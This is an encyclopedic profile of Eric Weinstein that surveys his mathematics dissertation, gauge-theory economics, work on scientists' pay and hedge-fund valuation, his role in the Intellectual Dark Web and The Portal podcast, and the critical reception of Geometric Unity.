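# Eric Weinstein: career, Geometric Unity and public remarks on AI

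## Mathematics, economics and finance before 2013

Eric Weinstein (born 1965) is an American with a doctorate in mathematics who has worked in economics and finance and hosted a podcast, The Portal. He coined the phrase "Intellectual Dark Web" for a loose network of political commentators. He also proposes a unified theory of physics, Geometric Unity, which physicists have mostly ignored or rejected. Before presenting the theory at Oxford in 2013, he worked on geometry, price indices, the pay of scientists and the valuation of hedge funds.

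Weinstein graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1985, at nineteen, and received his PhD from Harvard in 1992. The doctorate came from the mathematics department, though profiles often call it "mathematical physics", as MDWiki's *Eric Weinstein* does. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Eric Ross Weinstein* files the dissertation under differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and Tu, in *The Life and Works of Raoul Bott* (2006), lists Weinstein among the students of Bott, a Harvard topologist. Weinstein disputes this. In posts and interviews collected by The Portal Wiki, a community site about his work, he maintains that he had no adviser and that Bott lent his name to get the thesis past the university. The Genealogy Project gives Bott the unusual title "Formal Advisor", which is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. Tu's article makes no such distinction,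 and Bott read its original version and vouched for its essential correctness.

After Harvard, Weinstein held research posts in mathematics at MIT, physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and economics back at Harvard, according to *Eric Weinstein*, a speaker's biography from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The Portal Wiki's *Eric Weinstein* also lists a Sloan Foundation grant and work at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an economics institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Neither source gives dates. The Institute's biography says he then co-founded the Natron Group in Manhattan. Press reports in 2013 described Natron as a hedge fund and Weinstein as an economist and consultant there. His next employer was Thiel Capital.

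### The dissertation

Most of this work, including the economics, draws on gauge theory. In a gauge theory, the fields can be described differently at each point without changing the physics. Because descriptions at two points may not match, the theory needs a rule, called a connection, for carrying a quantity along a path and comparing it with the quantity at the other end. If a quantity carried around a closed loop comes back changed, the change measures curvature.

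In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve spacetime. *Time and symmetry in models of economic markets* (Smolin, 2009) illustrates this with a ruler that goes round a closed path and returns pointing another way. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, uses gauge fields of a kind that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. No agreed theory joins general relativity and the Standard Model. String theory, a research programme that treats particles as vibrating strings, aims to supply one, and it needs more than four dimensions. That is one reason physicists want to know how Yang-Mills fields behave in higher dimensions.

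Weinstein's dissertation, "Extension of Self-Dual Yang-Mills Equations Across the Eighth Dimension", takes up a special case. The strength of a gauge field, $F$, is a 2-form, roughly an object that assigns a value to every small patch of surface. In a space of $n$ dimensions an operation written $*$ turns a $k$-form into an $(n-k)$-form, its dual. In four dimensions the dual of a 2-form is again a 2-form, so a field can equal its own dual:

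$$F = {*F}.$$

This first-order equation is much easier to handle than the second-order Yang-Mills equation, and its solutions also solve the Yang-Mills equation. Every gauge field obeys the Bianchi identity, $DF = 0$, where $D$ is the derivative that goes with the connection. Replacing $F$ with $*F$ turns the identity into $D{*F} = 0$, which is the Yang-Mills equation in empty space. The solutions include instantons, and in the 1980s Simon Donaldson used the space of all such solutions to tell four-dimensional shapes apart.

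In eight dimensions $*F$ is a 6-form, and setting it equal to $F$ makes no sense. The repair is to bring in an extra 4-form, $\Omega$. The product $\Omega \wedge F$ is a 6-form, its dual is a 2-form, and one can ask for

$$*(\Omega \wedge F) = \lambda F$$

with $\lambda$ a constant. As long as $\Omega$ is closed (its own derivative vanishes), the Bianchi argument goes through as before. But $\Omega$ singles out directions in space. The four-dimensional equation keeps its form under every rotation, the eight-dimensional one only under rotations that leave $\Omega$ alone, and for the best-known choice of $\Omega$ these form a group, Spin(7). The 28 components of $F$ then fall into a block of 21 with $\lambda = 1$ and a block of 7 with $\lambda = -3$. Setting the smaller block to zero gives seven equations. The usual condition that removes the redundancy of description makes an eighth, which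 matches the eight components of the underlying gauge potential. (In four dimensions the count is three plus one.)

Corrigan, Devchand, Fairlie and Nuyts had published this equation in 1983 and classified the cases up to eight dimensions. *On self-dual Yang-Mills fields in eight and seven dimensions* (Loginov, 2003) starts from their version. MDWiki therefore overstates Weinstein's contribution when it credits him with showing that self-duality was not limited to four dimensions.

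His own contribution was narrower. In Baulieu, Kanno and Singer's *Special Quantum Field Theories In Eight And Other Dimensions* (1998), the MIT mathematician Isadore Singer, the third author, reports learning from Weinstein in 1990 about eight-dimensional self-duality for Einstein manifolds (a class of evenly curved spaces) and for fields tied to the spin bundle (the structure that carries electron-like fields). The paper cites Corrigan and co-authors first, then credits Weinstein with constructing special instantons, computing the dimension of their solution space and noting the importance of the groups Spin(7) and SU(4), and it cites his thesis for the details.

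The Portal Wiki's *Extension of Self Dual Yang-Mills equations across the 8th dimension (Content)* summarises the thesis by chapter. One of the solutions is on the eight-dimensional sphere, where no 4-form stays fixed when carried around the space, so the extra structure has to come from the bundle in which the field lives. In a late section, Weinstein considers a space inside a larger one and recovers the charges of the Standard Model's particles from the group Spin(10). Physicists had known since the mid-1970s that one family of particles fits a 16-dimensional representation of that group. Weinstein added a geometric origin for the group, an idea that Geometric Unity later builds on.

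### The 1987 equations

Weinstein has also claimed that in 1987, as a graduate student, he found equations that came to dominate his field in 1994. He apparently means the Seiberg-Witten equations, which couple a simple gauge field to a spinor, the kind of field that describes an electron. One equation sets the self-dual part of the field strength equal to a quadratic expression in the spinor, and the other is a version of Dirac's equation for the spinor. From late 1994 these equations replaced Donaldson's instantons as the standard tool for studying four-dimensional shapes, because they gave much the same information with far less work.

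The independent evidence begins in 1990, with Singer's recollection, and concerns the eight-dimensional equations. These are linked to the Seiberg-Witten equations. Baulieu and colleagues took the seven Spin(7) equations and assumed that nothing varies in four of the eight directions. Four components of the gauge field then behave as a spinor, three of the equations become the quadratic condition, and the other four become Dirac's equation. The result is the non-abelian Seiberg-Witten system, a more complicated version of the Seiberg-Witten equations that changed the field.

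That makes it plausible that someone working on these problems in the late 1980s came near the later equations, but it doesn't show that Weinstein wrote them down. The reduction dates from 1997, when researchers already knew what to look for, and it starts from equations that Corrigan and co-authors published in 1983. So far, the only evidence for the 1987 date is Weinstein's own account. Dated notes or a witness could settle the matter, but Bott died in 2005 and Singer in 2021.

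### Geometric marginalism

In the early 1990s, Weinstein and the economist Pia Malaney began applying gauge theory to price indices. Malaney's 1996 Harvard thesis contains a chapter they wrote together, and Weinstein now calls the programme geometric marginalism.

Prices depend on units, which is the reason for trying gauge theory here. A trader learns nothing just from seeing that one currency's numbers are bigger than another's. But if a trader changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and ends with more dollars than at the start, the gain is real whatever the units. Smolin, a theoretical physicist, identifies exchange ratios with a connection and the profit on a closed cycle with curvature.

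An inflation index has to compare prices over time while people change what they buy. The index that François Divisia introduced in 1925 handles this by continuous updating. At each instant it adds up the percentage changes in prices, weighting each good by its current share of spending:

$$d\log P = \sum_i s_i \, d\log p_i.$$

Suppose there are two goods, A and B, and only the price of A changes. It doubles while A takes half of spending. Tastes then shift so that A takes a quarter, and afterwards the price of A halves.

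| Stage | Price of A | A's share of spending | Divisia index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A doubles in price | 2 | 1/2 | $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ |
| Tastes shift | 2 | 1/4 | 1.41 |
| A halves in price | 1 | 1/4 | $2^{0.5-0.25} = 2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$ |

Every price is back where it began, but the index shows 19 per cent inflation. If tastes then drift back to the original half, the whole economy has returned to its starting point and the index still stands at 1.19. Four such rounds would double the index, which most people would call a defect.

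The 1996 work treats an economy's history as a path through baskets and prices, with a connection that carries value along the path. In Smolin's account, the result is the Divisia index itself. Malaney and Weinstein do not propose a formula that gives 1 here. The leftover 1.19 is then curvature, corresponding to the ruler's change in direction when it returns to its starting point.

Their 2021 draft, which they presented at the University of Chicago's Money and Banking Workshop, examines changing tastes in more depth. The usual ideal, the Konüs cost-of-living index, measures the cost at new prices of staying on the same indifference curve, the set of baskets a household likes equally well. Once tastes change, the old curve no longer exists, and someone must decide which new curve counts as equally good. The draft's rule for this is a connection on the infinite-dimensional space of all preferences.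 Nguyen (2021), in *A Response to Economics as Gauge Theory*, explains the rule more plainly. To first order, a change in tastes is neutral if it preserves the value assigned to the cheapest baskets and moves those baskets only along their indifference curves.

For a household whose spending shares do not depend on prices or income, that rule gives 1.19 again in the example above. While A's price changes, the rule keeps the household on one indifference curve and measures the change in cost, a factor of $2^{0.5}$ when the price rises and $2^{-0.25}$ when it falls. While tastes change, the cheapest basket moves along the budget line, which just touches the indifference curve, so the rule treats the household as neither better nor worse off. Anyone who thinks an index must return to 1 when prices return to their starting values will reject this result. The argument for it is that the household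 had different tastes when the price rose and when it fell, so the two changes in cost need not cancel.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician trained in gauge theory, thinks the machinery adds nothing. His main complaint is that the draft's formula for the index holds for any connection, because it amounts to dividing an adjusted price by a base price, with the adjustment left open. The first of the draft's two conjectures seems to be that its rule is the natural one. Nguyen answers with a simpler rule that meets the stated conditions, in which equal spending means equal welfare. He argues that the second conjecture is true by standard gauge theory and does not show how to compute a particular index.

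This counterexample refutes the conjecture as worded. It is useless as a measure of inflation, since it would give an index of 1 even if every price doubled. Malaney and Weinstein could reply that some further economic condition excludes it, but they would have to state that condition, and Nguyen's point is that they have not.

Some of this work had precedents. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) credits Hulten (1973) with the result that the Konüs index becomes a Divisia index when doubling every quantity doubles utility. Fisher and Shell had written on cost-of-living indices under changing tastes in 1972. Malaney and Weinstein contributed the geometric language and claimed that it was the right one to use.

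Few economists have taken up gauge theory. Nguyen says the 1996 thesis had little impact on the field and the 2021 draft had yet to persuade economists, though he notes that he has no training in economics. He was responding to Weinstein's remark that economists "don't know how to calculate inflation" because they don't know gauge theory. The warmer responses came from outside mainstream economics. Smolin argued in 2009 that economics needs gauge theory to describe markets out of equilibrium, and that May Malaney gave a talk on the subject, *A New Marginalism*, at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada. In December 2025 the economist Robert Murphy interviewed Weinstein, and in *Ep. 471 Reaction to Eric Weinstein on Gauge Theory in Economics* he urged both mainstream economists and his own Austrian school to consider the proposals. These responses don't show that any statistical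 agency or body of applied work uses the method.

### Scientists' pay and visas

Weinstein's other economic subject was the labour market for scientists, which he studied as part of the NBER's Science and Engineering Workforce Project under the Harvard economist Richard Freeman. His main paper on it, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking reissued in 2017, starts from the premise that long-term labour shortages do not arise naturally in a market economy. If employers can't find enough physicists, pay should rise until they can. He therefore takes a "shortage" that lasts for decades as a sign that someone is holding pay down.

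He names the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. The Portal Wiki's *H-1B Visa* sets out the argument. He contends that a 1986 internal NSF study projected that the market would push salaries for new science and engineering PhDs above $100,000. He says the agency kept that study quiet and publicised another, which forecast a shortfall of 675,000 bachelor's degrees by 2011. The second study counted the falling number of 22-year-olds but left out wages and demand. Its forecast helped to pass the Immigration Act of 1990, which created the H-1B visa for skilled temporary workers. Foreign students and researchers accepted low pay partly because the job came with a route into the country. As a result, Weinstein argues, unemployment among new mathematics PhDs rose from 2 to 11 per cent by 1995.

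Outside evidence supports the attack on the shortfall forecast. A House subcommittee held a hearing in 1992 on how the NSF had produced its numbers, which damaged the forecast's credibility. The premise about shortages is weaker. A PhD takes years, so the supply of graduates responds late to a pay rise and then often overshoots. Freeman himself had described such cycles among engineers in the 1970s. They could explain some shortages and gluts without anyone having planned them.

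Intent is even harder to establish. Weinstein has posted a photograph of a passage that he says comes from the hidden study, predicting that an influx of foreign PhDs "will hold down the level of PhD salaries". If he is right about its source, NSF analysts foresaw the effect. That would not show that the agency wanted it, or that Congress passed the act for that reason. The H-1B also covers specialty occupations of every kind, not just research science. Weinstein calls this a conspiracy, but the documents he cites do not establish one.

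Weinstein published his remedy in the *International Labour Review* in 2002. He drew on Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome when rights are clear and tradeable. Weinstein proposed treating access to a country's labour market as a right that its workers own. Employers who wanted to hire from abroad would have to buy that right, and the money would go to the workers who face new competition. At present, employers keep the gain.

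### Hedge funds and mortgage securities

Also in 2002, Weinstein and Adil Abdulali published an article in the trade magazine *Risk* on how funds value mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the payments from pools of home loans. Many of these securities rarely trade, so a fund manager has to estimate their prices, and the manager's fees and reputation depend on the estimates. Suppose a fund's true monthly returns alternate between a gain of 4 per cent and a loss of 2 per cent. A manager who reports 1 per cent every month shows the same average but hides the risk from investors until the fund has to sell.

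The Institute for New Economic Thinking's biography ranks the article "among the earliest in the literature" to point out the dangers of such securities. The article preceded the financial crisis by about five years, but it was not the first warning. Askin Capital Management's hedge funds, which held mortgage securities and had reported some of them at the manager's own prices, collapsed in 1994. In 2001 Clifford Asness, Robert Krail and John Liew showed that hedge funds' reported returns lagged market movements, as they would if the funds used stale or manipulated prices. The article's date alone does not make it a forecast of the crisis, because it warned of biased valuation, and mass default on home loans set off the crisis in 2007.

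## Thiel Capital, the Intellectual Dark Web and The Portal, 2013 to 2026

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, founded Thiel Capital in 2011 as his private investment firm. It supports his other ventures and makes its own investments. The firm is separate from Founders Fund, his better-known venture capital firm, though some summaries wrongly place Weinstein at the latter. For example, an automated summary of *Joe Rogan Experience #2503*, a 2026 podcast episode, calls him a managing director at Founders Fund.

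Weinstein was a managing director at Thiel Capital. Profiles usually date the job from 2013 to 2022, and other evidence is consistent with those years but doesn't confirm them. Newspapers still described him as working at Natron in May 2013. He recalled in 2019 that he met Thiel in his late forties, or between about 2012 and 2015. *The New Yorker* described him as a managing director in May 2021, and *The Wall Street Journal* as a former one in September 2025.

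Weinstein's work at Thiel Capital is harder to describe. In their 2019 conversation, transcribed in The Portal Wiki's *1: Peter Thiel* (2019), he calls Thiel "my good friend and employer" and describes their politics as somewhat opposite and their ideas as "cross pollinated". He adds that Thiel almost never mentions him in public. Neither man discusses in that conversation any deals that Weinstein worked on.

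### The Intellectual Dark Web

Weinstein's best-known phrase is "Intellectual Dark Web". According to The Daily Dot, he came up with it "somewhat sarcastically" after a 2017 dispute involving his brother Bret, a biologist at Evergreen State College in Washington state. Bret had objected to a plan that asked white students and staff to stay off campus for a day, and protests followed. The first recorded use of the phrase is from that year, on the neuroscientist Sam Harris's podcast. It alludes to the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. Weinstein used it for people who reached their audiences through podcasts and video, outside what he calls the "gated institutional narrative", the range of stories that established media will carry.

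The phrase "Intellectual Dark Web" became famous on 8 May 2018, when *The New York Times* published *Meet the Renegades of the Intellectual Dark Web* by Bari Weiss, one of its opinion editors. The article (Weiss, 2018) opens with a dinner at a Los Angeles restaurant with Weinstein, Harris, the talk-show host Dave Rubin and their spouses. They argued that within a decade it had become heresy to say, for example, that men and women differ biologically. Weiss defined the group as "iconoclastic thinkers, academic renegades and media personalities" in a running conversation. She also included the psychologist Jordan Peterson, the commentators Ben Shapiro and Christina Hoff Sommers, the podcaster Joe Rogan, the writer Ayaan Hirsi Ali, and Bret Weinstein and his wife, the biologist Heather Heying. Some of them considered themselves liberals and others conservatives.

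Critics first disputed the claim that these people had been shut out. Farrell (2018), in *The "Intellectual Dark Web," Explained*, reported disbelief that Shapiro, a regular on cable news, had been included. Reason's *The 'Intellectual Dark Web' Is Just Rehashing Old P.C. Controversies* noted that the leading figures had television slots, speaking tours and hundreds of thousands of followers, and still called themselves underdogs. This criticism is fair for Shapiro and Harris, but less fair for Bret Weinstein and Heying, who resigned from Evergreen after the protests and built their following afterwards.

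Other critics doubted that the group had anything new to say. Jacob Hamburger traced its complaints to Reagan-era conservative campaigns against political correctness. Jonah Goldberg, a conservative, thought the name was a marketing label for people who shared a dislike of liberal orthodoxy. David French replied that attacks like these confirmed the need for such a movement.

Weiss, in a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018), credits Weinstein himself with the term "audience capture", the risk that speakers who depend on their audiences for income will keep telling them stories they already like. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed 79 million YouTube comments and found that people who commented on Intellectual Dark Web channels were more likely than a control group to be commenting on alt-right channels some years later. But commenters are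 a small and unusual minority of viewers, and the data don't show whether the videos changed them or they were already moving that way.

The network split over Donald Trump. Arc Digital's *What Happened to the Intellectual Dark Web?* recounts that after the 2020 election, Harris handed in his "imaginary membership card to this imaginary organization" and complained that some of the others were "sounding fairly bonkers". Weinstein responded that December in a podcast episode called "Cashing Out My Trump & IDW Positions".

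The episode notes from Kast Media, the show's publisher, are milder than the episode's title. They list three spoken essays. The first explains why Weinstein had spent four years calling Trump an existential risk without showing contempt for Trump's voters. The second covers Trump's refusal to accept the result. The third discusses loyalty to friends whom others accuse of wrongdoing, to put Harris's complaint in context. Nothing in the notes amounts to a resignation like Harris's. Six years after Weiss's article, The Daily Beast's *Is Bari Weiss Embarrassed by the Intellectual Dark Web?* judged that many of the people in it "now appear to be completely nuts".

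### The Portal

That episode was also the last of The Portal, the podcast Weinstein had started in the summer of 2019. New episodes came out about once a fortnight, with a median length of just under two hours, according to Play Podcasts. Most were interviews, and the rest were spoken essays by Weinstein. His guests included the film director Werner Herzog, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the economist Tyler Cowen and the physicist Roger Penrose.

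Episode counts differ slightly because of the numbering. Kast Media's *The Portal* (2020) has 44 episodes, of which 43 are numbered 0 to 42 and one is an unnumbered special from April 2020 in which Weinstein released his Oxford lecture on Geometric Unity. Some later introductions, including one by the British podcast Triggernometry in late 2024, describe him as still hosting the show, but the last episode in its feed is dated 2 December 2020.

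Thiel was the first guest, and he and Weinstein spent the episode discussing the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress in fundamental science and much technology has slowed since about the early 1970s. Thiel had made the argument in public since 2011, according to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026). On The Portal he put the break between 1968 and 1973, and Weinstein put it between 1972 and 1974. Both exempted computing. Thiel says the "world of bits" kept moving while the "world of atoms" (transport, energy, materials) slowed down. Weinstein suggested taking the screens out of a room and asking how anyone could tell, apart from design, that the year is not 1973.

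They were less sure of the cause. There might be no useful discoveries left to make, or the culture might have stopped looking for them. As an example of the first possibility, Weinstein cited the 1968 discovery of the quark, which changed physicists' understanding of what protons and neutrons are made of but had no visible effect on industry. Thiel wavered between the two explanations, but thought that regulation and cautious institutions had held back biology in particular.

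Weinstein's own contribution was the "embedded growth obligation", a promise that an institution can keep only if it goes on growing. If a professor trains ten PhD students over a thirty-year career and all of them expect to become professors, the number of professorships has to grow tenfold in thirty years, or about 8 per cent a year. Once growth falls short, the university can either admit that most students won't get such jobs or keep recruiting as before. Weinstein argued that an honest university loses out, because a dishonest rival can use its prestige to take the honest one's students. He concluded that almost all institutions are now "pathological".

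Thiel was more hopeful. He thought universities could have shortened their PhD programmes and admitted fewer people, and law firms could have paid their partners less. The arithmetic supports the pressure that Weinstein describes, but not his extension of it to almost every institution. Many organisations, such as fire brigades and primary schools, don't promise recruits a share in endless expansion.

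### The Distributed Idea Suppression Complex

In January 2020 Weinstein devoted two episodes of The Portal to what he calls the Distributed Idea Suppression Complex, or DISC. He uses "distributed" to mean that nobody is in charge. In his account, editors, referees, grant panels, hiring committees and journalists each protect their own standing, so they all resist ideas that would embarrass the leaders of a field.

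His main example, in the second episode, was his brother's work on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. As a graduate student, Bret Weinstein proposed that breeding practices had given laboratory mice unusually long telomeres, which would let them repair damaged tissue too well and make dangerous drugs look safe. He says he took the prediction to Carol Greider, who later shared a Nobel Prize for telomere research, and that her laboratory confirmed it without crediting him.

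Michael Hemann and Greider reported in 2000 that strains recently bred from wild mice had much shorter telomeres than standard laboratory strains. This supports the biology, but the episode relies on Bret Weinstein's account of where the idea for the experiment came from. He published his hypothesis with Deborah Ciszek in the refereed journal *Experimental Gerontology* in 2002, so any suppression was incomplete.

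It is hard to tell from a rejection whether the referees found an idea threatening or just wrong. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2019 study of what happened to life-science fields after a leading figure died early. Papers by people who had never worked with the dead scientist increased by about 8 per cent, and a disproportionate number of them became highly cited. Eminent scientists therefore seem to keep outsiders out of their fields. But few of those studied had held posts from which they could block papers or grants, and outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice. This process is milder than the one Weinstein describes, but it has some of the same effects.

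### How physics stalled, in Weinstein's account

By 2026 Weinstein had given a more detailed history in an interview with David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast. His account starts with changes in American science between 1965 and 1975.

One was the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. Since the Second World War the armed forces had paid for much physics research with no obvious military use, but the amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Over the same years journals came to rely more heavily on peer review, in which outside specialists judge a paper before publication, and academic jobs became scarce and insecure. In Weinstein's view, a young physicist now needed the approval of established ones at every step and could no longer risk working for years on an unpopular idea.

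In 1983 and 1984, the field turned to string theory. Physicists knew that most theories combining gravity with gauge fields in ten dimensions have anomalies, quantum effects that break the symmetries a theory depends on and make it inconsistent. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that the anomalies in a type of string theory cancel for a very small number of symmetry groups. Hundreds of physicists took up the subject within a few years. Weinstein argues that its leaders then treated every other approach as a waste of time. He made this case well before The Portal. The Portal Wiki's *Introduction to The Portal* lists a 2014 essay in which he nominated the belief that string theory is "the Only Game in Town" as a scientific idea ready for retirement.

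He also suggests that the stall may have been lucky. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb six and a half years later. Another discovery of that kind might have led to something worse. But his own example of the quark weakens this argument. Physicists have since found the W and Z particles and the Higgs boson, and none has led to a weapon, because the particles last a tiny fraction of a second and take enormous machines to make. Physics beyond the nucleus may be hard to use for any purpose.

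### The evidence on slowing progress

Economists broadly agree that productivity growth slowed. They use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, as a rough measure of technical progress. Robert Gordon estimates that it averaged 1.89 per cent a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. At the first rate productivity doubles in 37 years, and at the second in about 120. Growth rose to 1.03 per cent a year in the decade to 2004, when businesses were adopting the internet, and fell to 0.40 per cent in the next decade.

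These figures fit the date that Weinstein and Thiel give, but they fit Weinstein's proposed causes less well. Productivity growth also slowed after 1973 in western Europe and Japan, where the Mansfield Amendment didn't apply, and an explanation based on American science policy has to account for that slowdown.

A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, published in 2020, comes closer to measuring research itself. They start from an identity:

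$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took roughly 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half every 13 years.

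This strongly supports the view that ideas have become harder to find. It doesn't support a break around 1970, because the decline was well under way before then. It also makes the distinction between bits and atoms less clear, because chips were the great exception to stagnation in Thiel's account, yet the industry kept up its pace by hiring ever more people.

Evidence on science in particular is weaker. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers, scoring a paper as more disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing its references. Average scores fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Other researchers have since argued that much of the fall comes from gaps in the database, since a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the top score and older papers are more likely to lack them. In any case, the scores fell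 in every broad field, including many that had no equivalent of string theory.

In fundamental physics, the record supports Weinstein's claim of stagnation. Theorists had most of the Standard Model in place by the mid-1970s, and no collider experiment has yet forced them to replace it. Major discoveries since then, including neutrino masses, the accelerating expansion of the universe and gravitational waves, have not led to an accepted deeper theory. But the timing is a problem for his case against string theory. If physics stalled around 1973, the turn to string theory in 1984 can't have caused the stall and could at most have prolonged it.

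### Jobs, referees and string theorists

The loss of secure jobs is the best supported of the changes that Weinstein blames. The historian David Kaiser found that 1,053 physicists competed for 53 positions through the American Institute of Physics placement service in 1971. The Mansfield Amendment probably mattered less, because Congress loosened its wording within a year and the National Science Foundation took over some of the projects the military dropped.

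Peer review is older than he suggests. The Royal Society was using written referee reports in the 1830s. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent a referee a paper in which Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein, who was not used to this, withdrew the paper in anger. The referee was right, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before publishing elsewhere. But Weinstein is right that the practice spread late. *Nature* began sending all its papers to referees only in 1973, and the historian Melinda Baldwin has shown that scientists and politicians in the United States came to treat peer review as essential to science during that decade.

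It is less clear that this held physics back. Since 1991, theoretical physicists have posted their papers on an open server before peer review, and most of their colleagues read them there. A hostile referee can still make someone lose a grant or a job, which is Weinstein's stronger complaint, but can no longer stop other physicists from reading an argument.

Lee Smolin, who had welcomed Weinstein's economics, published a book in 2006 that made a similar case against string theory's hold on jobs and funding. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski replied that physicists had chosen the subject on its merits. Gravity follows from string theory without having to be added. In 1996, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used the theory to count the microscopic states of certain black holes, and their result matched the entropy physicists expected from Stephen Hawking's work. String theorists also point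 out that the natural energy scale of quantum gravity is about a million billion times beyond the reach of the Large Hadron Collider, so every rival theory is hard to test too.

That answers the charge that only fashion kept string theory going, but it doesn't show that the field divided its jobs sensibly among approaches. String theory has yet to make a confirmed prediction about particles, and the Large Hadron Collider has found none of the partner particles that many string theorists hoped for. There is a good case for funding several approaches when none can be tested, and that case doesn't depend on anyone having suppressed the alternatives.

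In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* published "The Rise of 'Conspiracy Physics'", in which the science writer Dan Kagan-Kans described a resentment of scientific authority that Weinstein and other podcasters were spreading. Weinstein's theory of the DISC gives him a partial defence, since it doesn't involve a plot. But he also explicitly calls the National Science Foundation's handling of scientists' pay a conspiracy. The measured slowdown could have happened even if every referee and grant panel had acted in good faith.

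### After Thiel Capital

Since leaving the firm, Weinstein has reached the public mostly through other people's shows. By June 2026 he had appeared on Rogan's podcast eight times. His third Triggernometry appearance, in late 2024, followed criticism of his refusal to endorse either candidate in that year's presidential election.

He has also joined the research team of the Galileo Project, which the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb founded to look for physical traces of extraterrestrial technology. He has said that he sought the post of White House science adviser, but the only source for this is his own word. In Trump's second term the job went to Michael Kratsios, who had also worked at Thiel Capital.

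## Geometric Unity, its critics and the replies, 2013 to 2026

Weinstein dates Geometric Unity to the 1980s, and he was writing about it in public before he had a podcast or a job with Thiel. In December 2009 he predicted 144 new particles of one kind and 16 of another, in posts collected in The Portal Wiki's *Theory of Geometric Unity*. Those numbers still follow from the theory's current form.

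The theory reached a wider audience through Marcus du Sautoy, Oxford's professor for the public understanding of science. The two had been postdocs together in the 1990s, according to The Aperiodical, and around 2011 Weinstein began explaining his ideas to du Sautoy in a New York bar. Du Sautoy invited him to lecture at Oxford's Clarendon Laboratory in May 2013. On 23 May du Sautoy wrote about the theory in *The Guardian*, under a headline suggesting that Weinstein might have solved the biggest problems in physics.

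The cosmologist Andrew Pontzen objected in *New Scientist* the next day that claims on this scale normally come with a technical paper. The science writer Jennifer Ouellette made a similar complaint about *The Guardian*'s coverage. Neither could judge the mathematics, because Weinstein had published no equations. He repeated the lecture on 31 May with physicists present, and *New Scientist* reported that most remained doubtful.

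The paper took nearly eight more years. Weinstein spoke to a small private session at a physics conference in 2016, and in 2018 he wrote that he had been slow to return to the work because physicists' response had bewildered him. In April 2020 he released a video of the Oxford lecture with a new preface and slides. A written draft followed on 1 April 2021. He chose the date, according to the theory's website, *Geometric Unity*, because he wants April Fools' Day to be an occasion for saying heretical things that one really believes. In a notice in the draft he calls it a "work of entertainment" and forbids others to build on it without his permission, although the theory needs other people to work on it.

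### Fourteen dimensions from four

A metric is the rule that turns coordinates into lengths, times and angles. In four dimensions it is a symmetric 4 × 4 table of numbers at each point, ten of them independent. In *Eric Weinstein's Theory of Everything Confirmed*, an interview with the cosmologist Brian Keating on the podcast *Into the Impossible*, Weinstein describes the ten numbers as four rulers, one of which is really a clock, and six protractors.

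General relativity begins with a spacetime that has a metric. Weinstein thinks this starting point causes a problem, because the definition of a spinor field, such as the electron's, depends on the metric. If gravity is a quantum field, the metric has no definite value between measurements, so it becomes unclear what an electron field is.

He therefore begins with a four-dimensional space, X, that has no metric. Superphysics' *The Observerse Recovers Space-Time* reproduces this part of the draft. Above each point of X, Weinstein places every metric the point could have. Specifying the point takes four numbers and specifying the metric takes ten, so the whole collection, Y, has 14 dimensions. Choosing one metric at every point of X picks out a four-dimensional slice of Y. Fields on Y can then be read along the slice, an operation mathematicians call a pullback. Weinstein compares Y to a record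 and the metric to the needle, since a listener hears only the groove under the needle. Because observers have access only to the slice, he doesn't have to curl the extra dimensions up very small to explain why nobody sees them, as string theorists do.

Most of the geometry of Y follows from its definition. In ten of its directions only the metric changes, and the metric at each point gives a natural way to measure those changes. Bryce DeWitt used a similar construction in quantum gravity in 1967. Lengths in the other four directions come from the same metric. Spinors can therefore be defined on Y before anyone chooses a metric on X, which is an elegant answer to the problem Weinstein started with.

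With one dimension of time and three of space, seven of the ten changes to a metric count as positive and three as negative. The one choice Weinstein has to make is to reverse the sign for the change that rescales everything at once, which makes the split six positive and four negative.

### Families of particles

In an even number of dimensions $n$, a spinor has $2^{n/2}$ components, so in 14 dimensions it has 128. Along the slice, the 14 directions divide into four that lie in it and ten that cross it, and the spinor divides to match:

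$$128 = 2^7 = 2^2 \times 2^5 = 4 \times 32.$$

The 4 is an ordinary spinor in spacetime. Observers who did not know about Y would see 32 varieties of this spinor and would take the differences between them for charges. The 32 is two sets of 16 with opposite charges. An electron, a neutrino, and up and down quarks in three colours make eight particles, and their antiparticles bring the total to 16, which is one family.

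This is the same 16-member family of Spin(10) that Weinstein used in his dissertation. In Superphysics' *Topological Spinors and Their Observation*, the draft adds a reason for the number ten, which Weinstein identifies with the ten components of the metric. He also cites as support that a family needs 16 members, including a right-handed neutrino, rather than 15. The discovery in 1998 that neutrinos have mass made a 16th member more plausible, but it supports every theory based on Spin(10) in the same way.

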